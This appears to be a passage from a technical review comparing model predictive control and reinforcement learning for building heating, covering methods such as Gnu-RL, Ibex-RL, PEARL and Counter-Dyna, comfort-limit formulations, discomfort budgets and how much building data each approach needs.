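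MB²C saved about 8% more energy than the earlier random-shooting controller, with similar comfort. Some of that gain may come from its ensemble of networks, since the earlier controller used only one. Both planners need only a model and a reward function, which can take any form.

### Differentiable MPC and Gnu-RL

Engineers usually fit a model to predict temperatures and then give it to a planner. Chen and colleagues object that the model with the smallest prediction error does not necessarily produce the best control. With differentiable MPC, which Amos and colleagues introduced in 2018, engineers can train the model based on the actions it leads to.

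The method uses a planner with a quadratic cost. For one zone with one heater, it chooses heating levels $u_t$ that minimise

$$\sum_{t}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,O\,(T_{t+1} - T^{*}_{t+1})^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,R\,u_t^2\right] \quad \text{with} \quad u_{min} \le u_t \le u_{max}$$

where $T^{*}$ is the target temperature, $O$ is the weight on missing it and $R$ is the weight on heating. The temperatures must follow the linear model.

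With a plan only one hour long, the solution is short enough to write out. If the room would reach $T_0$ without heating, and each kilowatt raises that by $b$ degrees, the best heating level within the limits is

$$u^{*} = \frac{O\,b\,(T^{*}-T_0)}{O\,b^2 + R}$$

In the cold Indiana example, $T_0$ is 18.4 °C and $b$ is 0.138. With a 20 °C target and $O$ = 1, the planner chooses about 7.7 kW of heat when $R$ = 0.01 and about 5.7 kW when $R$ = 0.02. If the old controller supplied 5.7 kW in similar hours, training can move $R$ towards 0.02, or change $b$, to reproduce that behaviour.

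Longer plans have no such simple formula, but any optimal plan must satisfy a set of equations called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Differentiating these equations shows how the plan would change if a parameter changed slightly. Training can then adjust the planner's parameters much as it would adjust the weights of a neural network.

Gnu-RL applies this method to buildings. The name refers to gnu calves, which can outrun predators within a day of birth, and the controller should likewise perform competently from its first day. Its model is a set of linear equations:

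$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t + B_u\,u_t + B_d\,d_t$$

Here $x$ contains the zone temperatures, $u$ the control actions, and $d$ the weather and other disturbances. For a two-zone warehouse with 27 disturbances, the three matrices contain only 62 numbers. Engineers choose the cost weights themselves and can set a higher comfort weight for occupied hours.

Training begins with the records of the existing controller. Gnu-RL adjusts its matrices to reduce

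$$L = \sum_t \Big(\lambda\,\lVert x_{t+1} - \hat{x}_{t+1}\rVert^2 + \lVert u_t - \hat{u}_t\rVert^2\Big)$$

where hats mark its own predictions and actions. The first term rewards accurate temperature predictions, and the second rewards copying the old controller. An engineer who has little confidence in that controller can increase $\lambda$ to reduce the importance of copying it.

Gnu-RL then takes over the building and continues learning with Schulman and colleagues' PPO algorithm, using the planner in place of PPO's policy network. It adds a little random noise to the planned action, observes the reward and updates the matrices. Chen and colleagues suggest subtracting the return that the old controller would have achieved in the same situation. A freezing day produces a poor reward under any controller, and without this correction the learner could attribute that reward to its own actions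 instead of the weather.

Gnu-RL is a hybrid in which a model-free algorithm adjusts a model-based planner. In a simulated office, it used 6.6% less energy than the best published reinforcement learning result for that building, with better comfort. It also ran for three weeks in a real conference room.

### Ibex-RL

Mulayim's team planned to use Gnu-RL in the Indiana house but found it impractical there, so they developed Ibex-RL from it. They replaced Gnu-RL's general matrices with the 2R1C circuit. The controller learns six physical values: $C$, $R_m$, $R_{out}$, $T_m$, the efficiency of the backup heater, and an effective area that converts sunshine into indoor heat. It also learns three cost weights, for temperature error, heat pump power and backup heater power.

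The team trained the controller by imitation on hourly records from November 2023, when the thermostat mostly held a constant temperature. The loss resembles Gnu-RL's, except that its adjustable weight applies to the copied actions. The team set this weight to 1,000, which reproduced the old controller's power use to within 0.11 kW but gave a temperature error of 0.64 °C. Other settings predicted temperature better, but when the team simulated an hour of full heating with those models, the house warmed far too little. A controller that underestimates its heater could behave badly from the first day.

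Once in operation, Ibex-RL plans the power of the heat pump and the backup heater. Its planner needs a quadratic cost, but the household's real costs have a different form. Mulayim and colleagues define them as

$$w_d\,\max_t u_t + \Delta t \sum_t \Big[w_e\,u_t + w_c\,\big|T_{t+1} - T^{*}_{t+1}\big|\Big]$$

The three terms penalize peak power, energy use and distance from the target temperature. The comfort price $w_c$ was $3 per degree-hour, so one hour at one degree off target counted as much as 20 kWh of electricity. The quadratic cost has no term for peak power, so Ibex-RL must learn weights that produce plans that also keep these household costs low.

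It does this every midnight with two separate updates:

1. It compares the day's predicted temperatures with the measured ones and adjusts the six physical values to reduce the squared error.
2. It evaluates its planned temperatures and power with the household cost above, then adjusts the three quadratic weights in the direction that would lower that cost.

On the first day, the updates ran every two hours so that the controller could correct its early mistakes sooner. Ibex-RL did not add exploratory noise in the house and always followed the plan it calculated to be best. This protects the occupants from random actions, but the controller collects little information about actions outside those plans.

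Ibex-RL reduces the engineering work by fitting a small model automatically, but an engineer still has to choose the circuit. According to the instructions for INFERLab's public code, users should change the physical model for each new environment to match its sensors and controls.

### PEARL

A conventional controller tries to keep the temperature steady, so existing records contain little information about how the building would behave under other conditions. Jeen and Cullen designed PEARL (Probabilistic Emission-Abating Reinforcement Learning) to gather data by deliberately disturbing the building for three hours before it starts planning. Engineers call this system identification.

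During those hours, each control signal follows a random walk within safe limits:

$$a_{t+1} = \max\big(a_{min},\,\min(a_{max},\,a_t + v_t)\big), \qquad v_t \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\Delta, \Delta)$$

PEARL explores by changing setpoints at random within fixed limits. If setpoints may range from 19 to 23 °C and change by at most 0.5 °C at a time, a random increase of 0.4 °C from 22.8 °C stops at 23 °C. The limit on each change protects equipment from sudden swings. PEARL takes this procedure from Lazic and colleagues, who used it in 2018 to learn how a data centre's cooling behaves. Their agent used 10% less energy than one trained on about fifty times as much data from normal operation.

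Three hours may be too short for a building that responds slowly. The Indiana circuit has a time constant of 4.5 hours, so three hours after a change in heating, its temperature has completed only about half of its eventual response. PEARL partly allows for this by updating its model with new data at the end of every day.

After the commissioning period, PEARL plans with the cross-entropy method. It draws candidate action sequences from a bell curve, keeps the 10% with the highest predicted rewards, and fits a new curve to them to draw the next set. After five rounds, it averages the surviving sequences and carries out the first action. To account for uncertainty, it simulates each candidate several times, each time using one network from the ensemble and drawing at random from that network's predicted bell curve. A plan that does well in simulations from only one network therefore gets a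 lower average score.

In a simulated building in Athens, agents using the cross-entropy method performed about 24% better on average than those using random shooting. Replacing ordinary networks with probabilistic ones made little difference. These results and the perfect-model test in Fresno suggest that search quality deserves at least as much attention as the type of neural network.

### Practising on the learned model

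Planning requires a new search at every step for as long as the building operates. The alternative is the Dyna scheme, in which a model-free learner practises on the model and produces an ordinary policy. Ruiz de Vargas, Raisch and colleagues (2026), in *Counter-Dyna*, use this version of the loop:

1. The current policy runs the building for a week, and the program stores every state, action and reward.
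2. The learner updates the policy, and the program refits its model to all the real records.
3. The program picks a random moment from those records and starts the model in the state recorded there. The policy then chooses actions for 24 simulated hours.
4. After many such practice runs, the learner updates the policy using both real and simulated experience, and the next real week begins.

The practice runs are short because the model bases each prediction on the previous one, so small errors accumulate. Starting the runs from many recorded moments still gives the learner plenty of variety.

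Earlier versions of Dyna predicted the entire next state, including the weather and electricity price forecasts. This gives the model a difficult task and fills the practice data with unnecessary errors, because the heat pump has no effect on the weather. Counter-Dyna predicts only what the action can change:

$$\tilde{z}_{l+1} = m(\tilde{z}_l,\, d_l,\, \tilde{a}_l)$$

Here $\tilde{z}$ is the simulated indoor temperature, $\tilde{a}$ is the simulated action, and $d$ contains the recorded time, weather and prices. Suppose the heat pump was off at six o'clock on a cold January evening. A practice run can start from that moment with the heat pump on, using the model to predict the indoor temperature and replaying the outdoor temperatures and prices recorded that evening. The network has to predict only one of the 19 numbers that the policy receives at each step.

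The learner also needs a reward for each imagined action. The team did not assume that the heat pump had an electricity meter, so they fitted a simple cost formula. The cost is zero when the heat pump is off, and otherwise depends linearly on its power setting, the price and the product of the two. In the simulated Brussels house, Counter-Dyna reached better rewards in five weeks of operation than PPO did in 50 weeks without a model.

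Replaying past weather and market prices is reasonable because one house cannot influence them. Replaying occupants' past behavior is harder to justify because they may react to the policy. If it overheats a room, someone may open a window, and a replay of an evening when the window stayed shut would miss that response.

Drgoňa and colleagues use a method called differentiable predictive control to train a policy on a learned model without trial and error. Because both the model and the policy are differentiable, the program can calculate how a small change to each policy weight would affect the predicted temperatures and energy use, then adjust the weights to reduce the total loss. For the six-room house, this took less than 100 seconds on an ordinary computer and produced a policy that outputs control actions for the next eight hours. The method doesn't require an existing controller to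 copy or an optimiser running in the building.

### Limits, inspection and changed targets

Supporters argue that a model lets engineers impose operating limits directly on the plan. In the Indiana example, a rule that every predicted temperature must be at least 17 °C would exclude any plan that leaves the heating off for three hours. A model-free agent would normally have to learn this limit from penalties, which means breaking it, at least in simulation.

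The learning controllers described here use this ability less than one would expect from the argument. Gnu-RL and Ibex-RL can impose strict limits on heating power, but both only penalize missing the temperature target. MB²C, PEARL and Counter-Dyna all put comfort in the reward, and differentiable predictive control penalizes violations of its limits. The 17 °C floor in the Indiana house was a separate safety rule that blocked lower setpoints from either controller after planning, so it did not help the planner avoid a cold house in advance.

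Penalising low temperatures is more practical than forbidding them because a strict limit can be impossible to meet. If a room is at 16 °C and the heat pump cannot warm it to 17 °C within the hour, no plan satisfies a strict 17 °C minimum, and the optimiser has no valid answer. With a penalty, it can still choose the least bad action. Model-based controllers therefore face much of the same weighting problem as model-free ones, but they can test a weight before using it. Every 12 hours, the MPC in Indiana simulated a range of comfort weights and found the lowest that kept the predicted average PPD under its 10% ceiling. It then increased that weight slightly for the day and reduced it for the night, using factors the engineers had tuned by hand.

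A stronger argument for learning a model is that engineers can inspect it, especially if it is a thermal circuit. They can compare its temperature predictions for the next day with the measured temperatures, or use it to predict the effect of one hour of full heating, as the Ibex-RL team did. The fitted values also have physical meanings. During the trial, Ibex-RL's effective solar area became negative, which implied that sunshine cooled the house, so that value alone revealed the fault. Engineers can also check a neural network's predictions, but its individual weights don't reveal faults in this way.

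A planner can also respond immediately when someone changes a limit. If the occupants raise the minimum temperature from 17 to 18 °C, the Indiana circuit stays the same, and the planner calculates that the unheated house will now fall below the minimum after about an hour and 17 minutes. The random-shooting, MPPI and cross-entropy planners likewise need only a new reward function. A Dyna policy may need more training after such a change, but it can train on the model without disturbing anyone.

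A learned policy can have this flexibility too. Drgoňa and colleagues give their policy the upcoming temperature limits as inputs and vary them during training, so the finished network can respond to a new comfort band. The SAC agents of Liebeskind and colleagues also received their distance from each comfort limit. Such a policy is reliable only for the kinds of limits it was trained on, whereas a planner can accept a limit not considered during training, provided its model still predicts well at those temperatures.

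## The case that the formulation matters more than the method

How a planner or a trained policy behaves depends on how its designers weigh energy against comfort. Any competent controller will leave the house cold if comfort counts for very little, and will use a lot of electricity to avoid a few chilly minutes if comfort counts for a great deal. Liebeskind and colleagues point out that published comparisons of MPC and reinforcement learning use only one formulation of the comfort limits for each method. A difference between two controllers may therefore come mostly from the limits rather than the method.

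### Soft and hard limits

Under the soft formulation, the controller may leave the comfort band at a price. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \big(\ell_k + w\,c_k\big)\Big]$$

where $\ell_k$ is the energy used in step $k$, $c_k$ is the number of degrees outside the band, and $w$ is the weight on discomfort. For a learning agent, this becomes the reward $r_k = -\ell_k - w\,c_k$. Each weight leads to a different compromise.

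The hard formulation has no such price. The controller minimises energy alone, choosing only among plans that stay inside the band:

$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \ell_k\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_k = 0 \;\text{ at every step}$$

With the hard formulation, the designer doesn't have to choose a weight. But a test in the simulated Brussels house can begin when the rooms are already too cold, so both MPC and learning agents have to approximate it there.

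### How each method approximates a hard limit

MPC uses an exact penalty. Suppose that keeping the living room at its minimum temperature for the next hour takes 5 kWh of extra electricity per degree. If the planner counts each kelvin-hour outside the band as 4 kWh, the best plan lets the room cool. At 6 kWh, the best plan holds the temperature, and raising the weight to 60 or 600 kWh does not change it. The 5 kWh threshold is the shadow price of the limit, meaning the marginal electricity use needed to meet it. Any weight above the highest shadow price gives the same plan as a hard limit, provided some plan can meet that limit. If none can, the planner still returns a plan, and a very large weight brings it close to the one with the least violation.

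This works because the penalty grows in proportion to the violation. With a squared penalty, the first hundredth of a degree adds almost nothing to the objective, so the optimal plan can let the temperature drift slightly outside the band however large the weight is.

A learning agent approximates the hard limit with a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a limit on total violations to the usual objective:

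$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_k \gamma_c^{\,k}\, c_k\Big] \le d$$

$J_r$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$, which here counts only energy. $J_c$ is the expected discounted violation, and $d$ is the amount the designer allows. The algorithm turns this into an ordinary weighted reward, but adjusts the weight during training. This adjustable weight is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, with the update

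$$\lambda \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - d),\; 0,\; \lambda_{max}\big)$$

Here $\hat{J}_c$ is an extra critic network's estimate of $J_c$, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. If the estimated violation is 5 above the allowance and $\eta$ is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.5, and the policy then trains with a heavier penalty on discomfort. When violations fall below the allowance, the weight decreases.

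The constraint applies only to an average over weather, starting conditions and time, so it does not limit any particular hour. A policy could satisfy it by keeping the building comfortable for nine mild weeks and letting it get cold in the tenth.

Setting $d = 0$ can solve this only where every violation is avoidable, because a sum of violations is zero only if each one is zero. Where some violation is unavoidable, the estimate always exceeds the allowance, and the multiplier keeps rising until it reaches its cap.

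### One house, twelve weights

Liebeskind and colleagues tried both formulations on the Brussels house with MPC, SAC and DDPG. DDPG outputs a single action and explores by adding noise to it. For the soft version, all three methods used twelve weights from 0.02 to 2. For the hard version, MPC used a weight of 1,000, while SAC and DDPG used a multiplier capped at 100. The team trained SAC and DDPG five times each from different random starts. When the family was at home, the comfort band reached between half a degree and three degrees on either side of 22.5 °C, depending on the test.

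These weights have no obvious unit, but they convert easily into electricity. Over a whole test, the total cost is

$$48E + wC$$

where $E$ is electricity use in kWh per square metre and $C$ is the violation in kelvin-hours. In a 192 m² house, one kilowatt-hour adds 48/192, or 0.25, to the cost, and one kelvin-hour adds $w$. One kelvin-hour is therefore worth $4w$ kWh. At $w = 2$, the controller should spend up to about 8 kWh to avoid one kelvin-hour, and at $w = 0.1$ only about 0.4 kWh. The learners' cap of 100 corresponds to 400 kWh, which is most of the 480 kWh or so that the house's PI controller used in two weeks.

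The results below are averages over three two-week tests outside summer.

| Controller | Formulation | Electricity (kWh/m²) | Violation (K h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI baseline | Follows a setpoint | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC | Soft, $w = 2$ | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC | Soft, $w = 2$ | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG | Soft, $w = 2$ | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC | Hard, weight 1,000 | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC | Hard, multiplier | 2.81 | 7.5 |
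| DDPG | Hard, multiplier | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| SAC | Soft, $w = 100$ | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| DDPG | Soft, $w = 100$ | 2.83 | 5.2 |

At $w = 2$, electricity use differed by only about 2% between the methods. Switching from $w = 2$ to the hard formulation raised electricity use by 7% with MPC, 33% with SAC and 30% with DDPG. The team concludes that the formulation and its weight affect energy use more than the algorithm does.

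In all ten hard training runs, the multiplier ended at its cap of 100, and the estimated violation was still positive. The learners' extra 30% or so therefore reflects a cap that the team chose, and a different cap could have given a different figure. The choice of a large weight mattered much less for MPC, where raising it from 100 to 1,000 changed energy use by 0.7%.

The weight had its greatest effect between about 0.05 and 0.4. In that range, avoiding one more kelvin-hour required between 0.08 and 0.6 kWh for the whole house. Between $w = 2$ and the hard formulation, each additional kelvin-hour avoided required about 13 kWh with MPC, 25 kWh with SAC and 75 kWh with DDPG. If a paper reports a single weight without saying where it lies on this curve, readers can learn little about how much energy its controller could save.

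At very low weights, leaving the heating off minimized the objective and produced 2,390 K h of violation in two weeks, or about seven degrees on average. MPC still left the heating off at $w = 0.07$, where this was a mistake. Over the two weeks, the objective was $0.07 \times 2390$, or about 168, with the heating off, and would have been about 111 with the plan from the hard MPC. But the MPC planned only 24 hours ahead and gave no value to warmth left in the house after that. The learners began heating at lower weights than MPC did.

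### Equal energy with twice the discomfort

The 2% difference between methods does not include comfort. At $w = 2$, SAC used about 10 kWh less than MPC in the whole house but caused 6.6 K h more discomfort, equivalent to 53 kWh at that weight. The total cost $48E + 2C$ is about 117 for MPC, 127 for SAC and 131 for DDPG. SAC and DDPG therefore did 9% and 12% worse than MPC on the objective all three controllers shared.

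Comparing energy use at equal discomfort is fairer. When the team lowered the MPC's weight from 2 to 0.375, its energy use fell by about 3% and its violations rose by a factor of 2.2, to roughly 2.10 kWh/m² and 14 K h. These values are almost the same as those of SAC and DDPG at $w = 2$. At this level of comfort, the choice of method hardly matters, which supports the case that the formulation matters more.

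The case fails when comfort requirements are stricter. MPC had 4.3 K h of comfort violations and used 2.30 kWh/m². The nearest learner, DDPG at a weight of 100, used 23% more electricity and had more violations. That difference is much larger than the 7% that the hard formulation added to MPC's consumption. The hard MPC used 8% less energy than the PI baseline, whereas the learners with multipliers used 11% to 13% more.

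Liebeskind and colleagues also compared the methods over a range of weights. For each controller, they drew a frontier through its best combinations of energy and discomfort, then counted how many of another controller's results it matched or beat on both measures. At the eight weights where every controller heated the house, the MPC frontier matched or beat 12 of SAC's 24 results and 17 of DDPG's. The SAC frontier matched or beat 7 of MPC's results, and the DDPG frontier matched or beat 3. MPC was clearly better in the two cold tests, while SAC was better in the mildest one.

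Some of the MPC's advantage comes from better information. It received a full 24-hour forecast, including the heat from people and appliances, and estimated the temperatures of the walls and floor from past measurements. The learners received forecasts for only a few times within the next 12 hours, and had no data on internal heat or past temperatures. The team had also fitted the MPC's model to the same simulated house that the MPC then controlled. Nobody has shown how much of the gap would remain if SAC had the same inputs.

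The weight mainly determines the compromise between energy and comfort that a controller is meant to reach, and the method determines how efficiently it reaches it. Changing the weight can change energy use enormously without making the controller any better, so the effects of weight and method should not be compared on energy use alone.

### The same question in many buildings

*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison in the Smart Buildings Challenge, a contest to control previously unseen buildings. The contest score gives 60% of its weight to comfort and 20% each to energy cost and carbon emissions, and lower scores are better. The MPC comparison kept the model and solver the same and changed only the treatment of the comfort band.

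With a large enough weight, the soft and hard versions scored the same, as the theory of exact penalties predicts. A weight of 10,000 watts per degree was marginally better than the hard limit on the 30 training scenarios. On 48 new buildings, it was 3.9% worse than the hard limit overall and 11.6% worse in Phoenix, because the shadow price varies with the building and climate. A weight of 3,000 was 7.5% worse than the hard limit in training and much worse on the new buildings, where its score was nearly five times as high. A very large weight is therefore safer than a carefully tuned one for a controller that must work in many buildings.

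That advice depends on how much comfort is worth. On the contest's scale, meeting the comfort band worsened the rest of the score by about 0.15 per unit of discomfort avoided, well below the comfort weight of 0.6. When the team rescored the same runs with a comfort weight of 0.006, a soft limit beat the hard one by 28%. If the owner places little value on the last fraction of a degree, keeping strictly within the comfort band wastes energy.

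The treatment of comfort also mattered for PPO, but for a different reason: two objectives can have the same best policy and still differ greatly in how easy they are to learn from. A fixed penalty at the contest's own weight should lead to the same best policy as a hard limit, since that weight is above the shadow price. But PPO did not learn to keep the zones comfortable with the fixed penalty. It eventually did much better with a multiplier that grew during training. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues suspect that the fixed penalty was too weak a signal, because all the zones in a building shared one reward, which did not show how much each zone had contributed.

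A third version of PPO replaced each action with the nearest one that a thermal model predicted would keep the zone comfortable. This kept violations low from the start, but energy use rose later in training, and the team did not find the cause.

On the contest's hidden buildings, PPO scored 0.059 with the fixed penalty, 0.050 with the corrected actions and 0.035 with the multiplier. MPC scored 0.012 with either formulation. The formulation made a large difference to PPO, but switching to MPC made a larger one. This is evidence against the view that the method is secondary. More training might have narrowed the gap, because the multiplier version was still improving when the team submitted it.

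Comfort is also only one part of a formulation. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026) added the cost of compressor wear to a heat pump's reward and found that, under this same reward, the learning algorithm determined the basic form of the policy. SAC learned to vary the compressor's power instead of repeatedly switching it on and off.

### A discomfort budget

A practical difficulty with weights is that nobody can tell from the number how uncomfortable a building will be. At $w = 2$, the Brussels house had 6.5 K h of violation with MPC and about twice as much with the learners. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, let the user choose an average amount of discomfort directly. After each step, their MPC updates an account:

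$$\eta_t = \eta_{t-1} + K_P\,(\alpha - v_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the budget for one step, $v_t$ is the violation that occurred, and the gain $K_P$ sets how strongly the controller responds. (This $\eta$ is unrelated to the step size in the multiplier update.) If the building has used less than its budget, the controller relaxes the temperature limits in its next plan to save energy. If the building has used more, the controller plans with a safety margin inside the usual band.

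With 15-minute steps, a budget of 0.005 K h per step allows an average violation of 0.02 K, or about 6.7 K h in two weeks. In a one-zone BOPTEST building, this setting reduced energy use by 31.9% and violations by 36.2% compared with the built-in controller. In three six-day tests in an occupied home, violations stayed close to or below the chosen budgets.

Like the learners' allowance $d$, the budget limits only an average. The temperature could stay three degrees below the minimum for two hours, using 6 K h, and still be within two weeks' budget. But the controller keeps tracking how much of the budget it has used while it runs the real building, whereas a multiplier normally stops changing when training ends. A budget also gives occupants a number they can understand, which seems a real improvement on asking them to choose $w$.

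### Why simulated rankings disagree

Most simulations rank MPC above model-free learning, but the size of the gap varies. Liebeskind and colleagues list one study of home energy in which a Q-learning policy saved 62% as much as MPC. In another, which covered a simulated year, SAC saved 7.1% and several versions of MPC saved 7.2% to 8.4%. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that MPC usually performs better when it has a good model. The cost reductions ranged from under 4% in two energy studies to 16% in a study of building temperature control.

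One reason for the variation is the quality of the model. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Space Heating* (Nagy, Kazmi and colleagues, 2018), MPC used the exact equations of the simulated house. With a constant electricity price, it saved 8.8% compared with a rule-based controller. A model-based learner that had to learn how the house behaved saved 7.2%, and a model-free learner saved 6.4% and caused the most discomfort, mostly while it was exploring. The MPC result is therefore an upper bound that is unattainable in a real building. In a separate test with a safety controller overriding some actions, the model-free agent coped better than the model-based learner.

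Forecasts matter in a similar way. Many simulations give MPC the exact future weather, which helps a planner directly. Reinforcement learning beat a linear MPC in a comparison that used realistic, imperfect forecasts on a system supplying several kinds of energy. However, Reiter and colleagues note that the studies favouring learning when models are poor did not include robust MPC, which plans for model errors. The results of those studies may reflect the weakness of a simple planner more than the strength of learning.

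Tuning can also reverse a ranking. *From Model-Based to Model-Free* (Biagioni, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods in a simulated five-zone office. Every method had the same soft comfort penalty, the same forecasts and a perfect model of the building, though PPO used the model only to generate practice data. The choice of comfort formulation therefore cannot explain the differences. Under a tariff with expensive afternoons, MPC had a cost of 1,315 on the study's scale when it planned one hour ahead and 1,067 when it planned four hours ahead. PPO beat MPC when MPC planned over short periods but not when it planned over long ones, so a researcher could obtain either ranking by choosing the planning period.

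The ranking also changed with the electricity tariff. Under the tariff with expensive afternoons, the best controller was a neural network policy trained by differentiating through the building model, the approach of Drgoňa and colleagues. It came within 1.8% of the optimum, the best result possible with perfect knowledge of the whole day. Under hourly market prices, the same kind of policy and a four-hour MPC were almost equal, at 3.4% and 3.5% above the optimum. When the building had to stay under a strict afternoon power limit, a four-hour MPC with a simplified model was best, though it was still 65% above the optimum. The best method therefore depended on the task, which supports a broader version of the argument about formulation, but methods can also differ substantially on the same task.

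### Combining planning and learning

Because the two methods have such different weaknesses, several teams have combined them. Reiter and colleagues describe three ways to do this. MPC can provide examples for a policy to copy, form part of the controller that runs the building (as in Gnu-RL), or estimate how good a situation is while a policy trains.

Another combination addresses the short planning period that left the Brussels house cold at low weights. In *Reinforced model predictive control (RL-MPC) for building energy management*, Arroyo, Manna and colleagues have the MPC plan a single step and use a learned value function to estimate all later costs. The MPC can still impose limits on that step, and the value function accounts for the benefit of a warm floor the next day.

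Biagioni and colleagues tested a simpler version of this idea by adding a learned cost to the end of each MPC plan, with separate parameters for each period of the day. With this addition, a one-hour plan cost 1,071 under the tariff with expensive afternoons, which was 19% less than an ordinary one-hour plan and almost as good as a four-hour one. Training is slow because it has to solve an optimisation problem at every simulated step, and the one-hour version took about six hours to train.

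The differentiable policy did best on average across the three tariffs. It also took less than a second to compute a simulated day, while the four-hour MPC took more than seven minutes. A later version of the study, *Comparative Analysis of Grid-Interactive Building Control Algorithms* (2024), reports that hybrids came close to the optimum on average, with less than 14% of the computing that traditional model-based methods need during operation.

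The hybrids were less reliable in unfamiliar weather. Biagioni and colleagues trained them on July weather and tested them on August weather, which included several days hotter than any in training. On the hottest day under the power limit, the optimal cost was 622. The cost was 2,419 for the MPC with a simplified model and no learned parts, about 3,850 for both the differentiable policy and the MPC with a learned final cost, and 4,305 for PPO. The learned controllers all cooled the building in advance, but not by enough for such a hot afternoon.

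## How much building data each approach needs

Agents can train in simulation for as long as needed, but a real building controlled in 15-minute steps provides only 96 decisions a day, or 35,040 a year. Liebeskind and colleagues used 1.2 million transitions for each learner, which would take 34 years to collect at that rate. They fitted the MPC's model on two weeks of ordinary operation, or 1,344 steps, about one nine-hundredth as much data.

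The ratio exaggerates the difference. The team chose 1.2 million transitions because simulation took little computation, and did not report how few would have been enough. The agents also had to handle comfort bands of many widths. Engineers had already decided that five temperatures and six thermal resistances describe the house, so the MPC needed the two weeks of records only to estimate the model's parameters.

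Other model-free studies still report needing years of data. *Low Emission Building Control with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, Abate and Cullen, 2022) reports that PPO and similar algorithms usually need around ten million samples in complex simulated tasks, which would take 285 years to collect at 15-minute steps. It also lists earlier building agents, including one that trained for eight simulated years and another that trained for ten and saved 5% in a university classroom.

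Data needs are better measured in weeks of operation than in samples. Halving the time step doubles the number of samples but adds no new weather, and readings taken 15 minutes apart in a house with high thermal mass are nearly the same.

### Counter-Dyna's five weeks

Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues compared PPO with and without a learned model in the simulated Brussels house. The agent switched the heat pump on or off once an hour, and the simulation used Belgian electricity prices from 2024. They trained Counter-Dyna, the version with a learned model, on five or ten weeks of real experience and plain PPO on ten or 50, using each week once and in calendar order. They repeated each experiment with 30 random seeds. All training ended just before 17 January. The tests covered the year's two coldest weeks, from 17 to 31 January, and a milder fortnight from 19 April.

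Plain PPO settled after about 30 weeks, and the ten-week PPO runs showed no sign of settling. Counter-Dyna took five weeks to pass the level at which PPO settled, and it appeared to settle in the sixth. Its results also varied much less from seed to seed.

Five weeks of hourly control involves 840 decisions, compared with 5,040 in 30 weeks. The Counter-Dyna agent made up for having less real data by training on 20 simulated hours for every real one. By the end of the five weeks, it had trained for 16,800 hours, or nearly two years, on the learned model. The agent did worse with only ten simulated hours per real hour, and raising the number from 20 to as many as 100 made little difference by the fifth week.

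The team reports a tenfold gain, comparing five weeks with the full 50-week run. Plain PPO had settled by week 30, so the gain measured to that point is sixfold. Even that figure is approximate, because a week's reward depends on the weather as well as the policy. The 50-week runs began around the end of January, so week 30 fell in late August, and the curve may have flattened partly because of the season.

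After ten weeks of training, Counter-Dyna also cost 5.3% less than PPO trained for ten weeks in the January test and 17.0% less in the spring test. After five weeks, the savings were 3.5% and 13.2%. PPO trained for 50 weeks cost about the same as Counter-Dyna but caused more discomfort, even though its training year had included the spring test fortnight.

These savings cover only runs with less than 100 K h of total discomfort. Leaving out the failures makes the costs comparable, but an owner who trains one agent in one building also needs to know how likely the agent is to fail. The detailed plots show only the best four of the 30 runs in each group, chosen for low cost on the test period itself among runs with less than 30 K h of discomfort in January. An owner could not make this selection, because it requires running 30 policies through the same January. In that fortnight, the selected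 Counter-Dyna runs had around 20 K h of discomfort and the selected PPO runs under 10, so some of the saving came from a slightly colder house. This was consistent with the reward, which priced a kelvin-hour at about €1.90 for the whole house.

Across all 30 seeds, without this selection, Counter-Dyna still had less discomfort on average, and less variation, than 50-week PPO. An hourly thermostat that switched the heat pump on below 21.5 °C, with no training, cost less than even the selected PPO runs. The selected Counter-Dyna runs beat the thermostat, although the simulator favours on/off control because it has no start-up losses.

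When the team replaced PPO with SAC and let it vary the heat pump's power, Counter-Dyna's advantage was less clear. Counter-Dyna did best in spring after ten weeks, but after five weeks it was slightly more expensive and less comfortable in that season than SAC was after 50 weeks. The team had tuned these runs less thoroughly.

### How accurate the five-week model was

The team also checked the temperature model built from five weeks of data. They ran it for a day at a time, first with actions the agent had taken in the house and then with different ones.

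| Error over one day | Actions from the training data | Unfamiliar actions |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error | 0.08 °C | 0.90 °C |
| Mean absolute error | 0.19 °C | 1.66 °C |

The table cannot be right as printed. Root mean square error gives extra weight to large errors, so it can never be smaller than the mean absolute error for the same set of errors. For example, errors of 0 and 2 °C have a mean of 1 °C and a root mean square of 1.41 °C. Swapped labels would explain the figures, as would calculating the two measures on different data. By either measure, the model's error was roughly ten times larger on unfamiliar actions.

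Those are the actions that matter, because the agent trains on the model to try things it has not done. Errors of 1 °C or more are large compared with a comfort band a few degrees wide, yet the policies trained on this model worked. One likely reason is that an on/off agent mostly has to rank two choices correctly, and the reward formula was still accurate, explaining 98% of the variation in reward.

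Three further conditions made learning easier than it would be in a real house. The agent had perfect forecasts of weather and prices. The simulator reset the house to a new operating point at the end of every week. The team also tuned the training settings by hand, using simulated weeks that are not counted in the five weeks.

### Earlier learned models and the use of resets

Earlier model-based agents needed far longer than Counter-Dyna. According to Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues, Gao and Wang found in 2023 that adding a learned model made SAC and a form of deep Q-learning converge 25% to 38% faster, but their agents still needed at least 46 weeks. Their model also had to predict the weather and prices, which probably explains part of the difference.

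*Reinforcement Learning in Building Controls* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of algorithm in another simulator. The model-based agent learned from less data but controlled the building somewhat less well on the summer test days.

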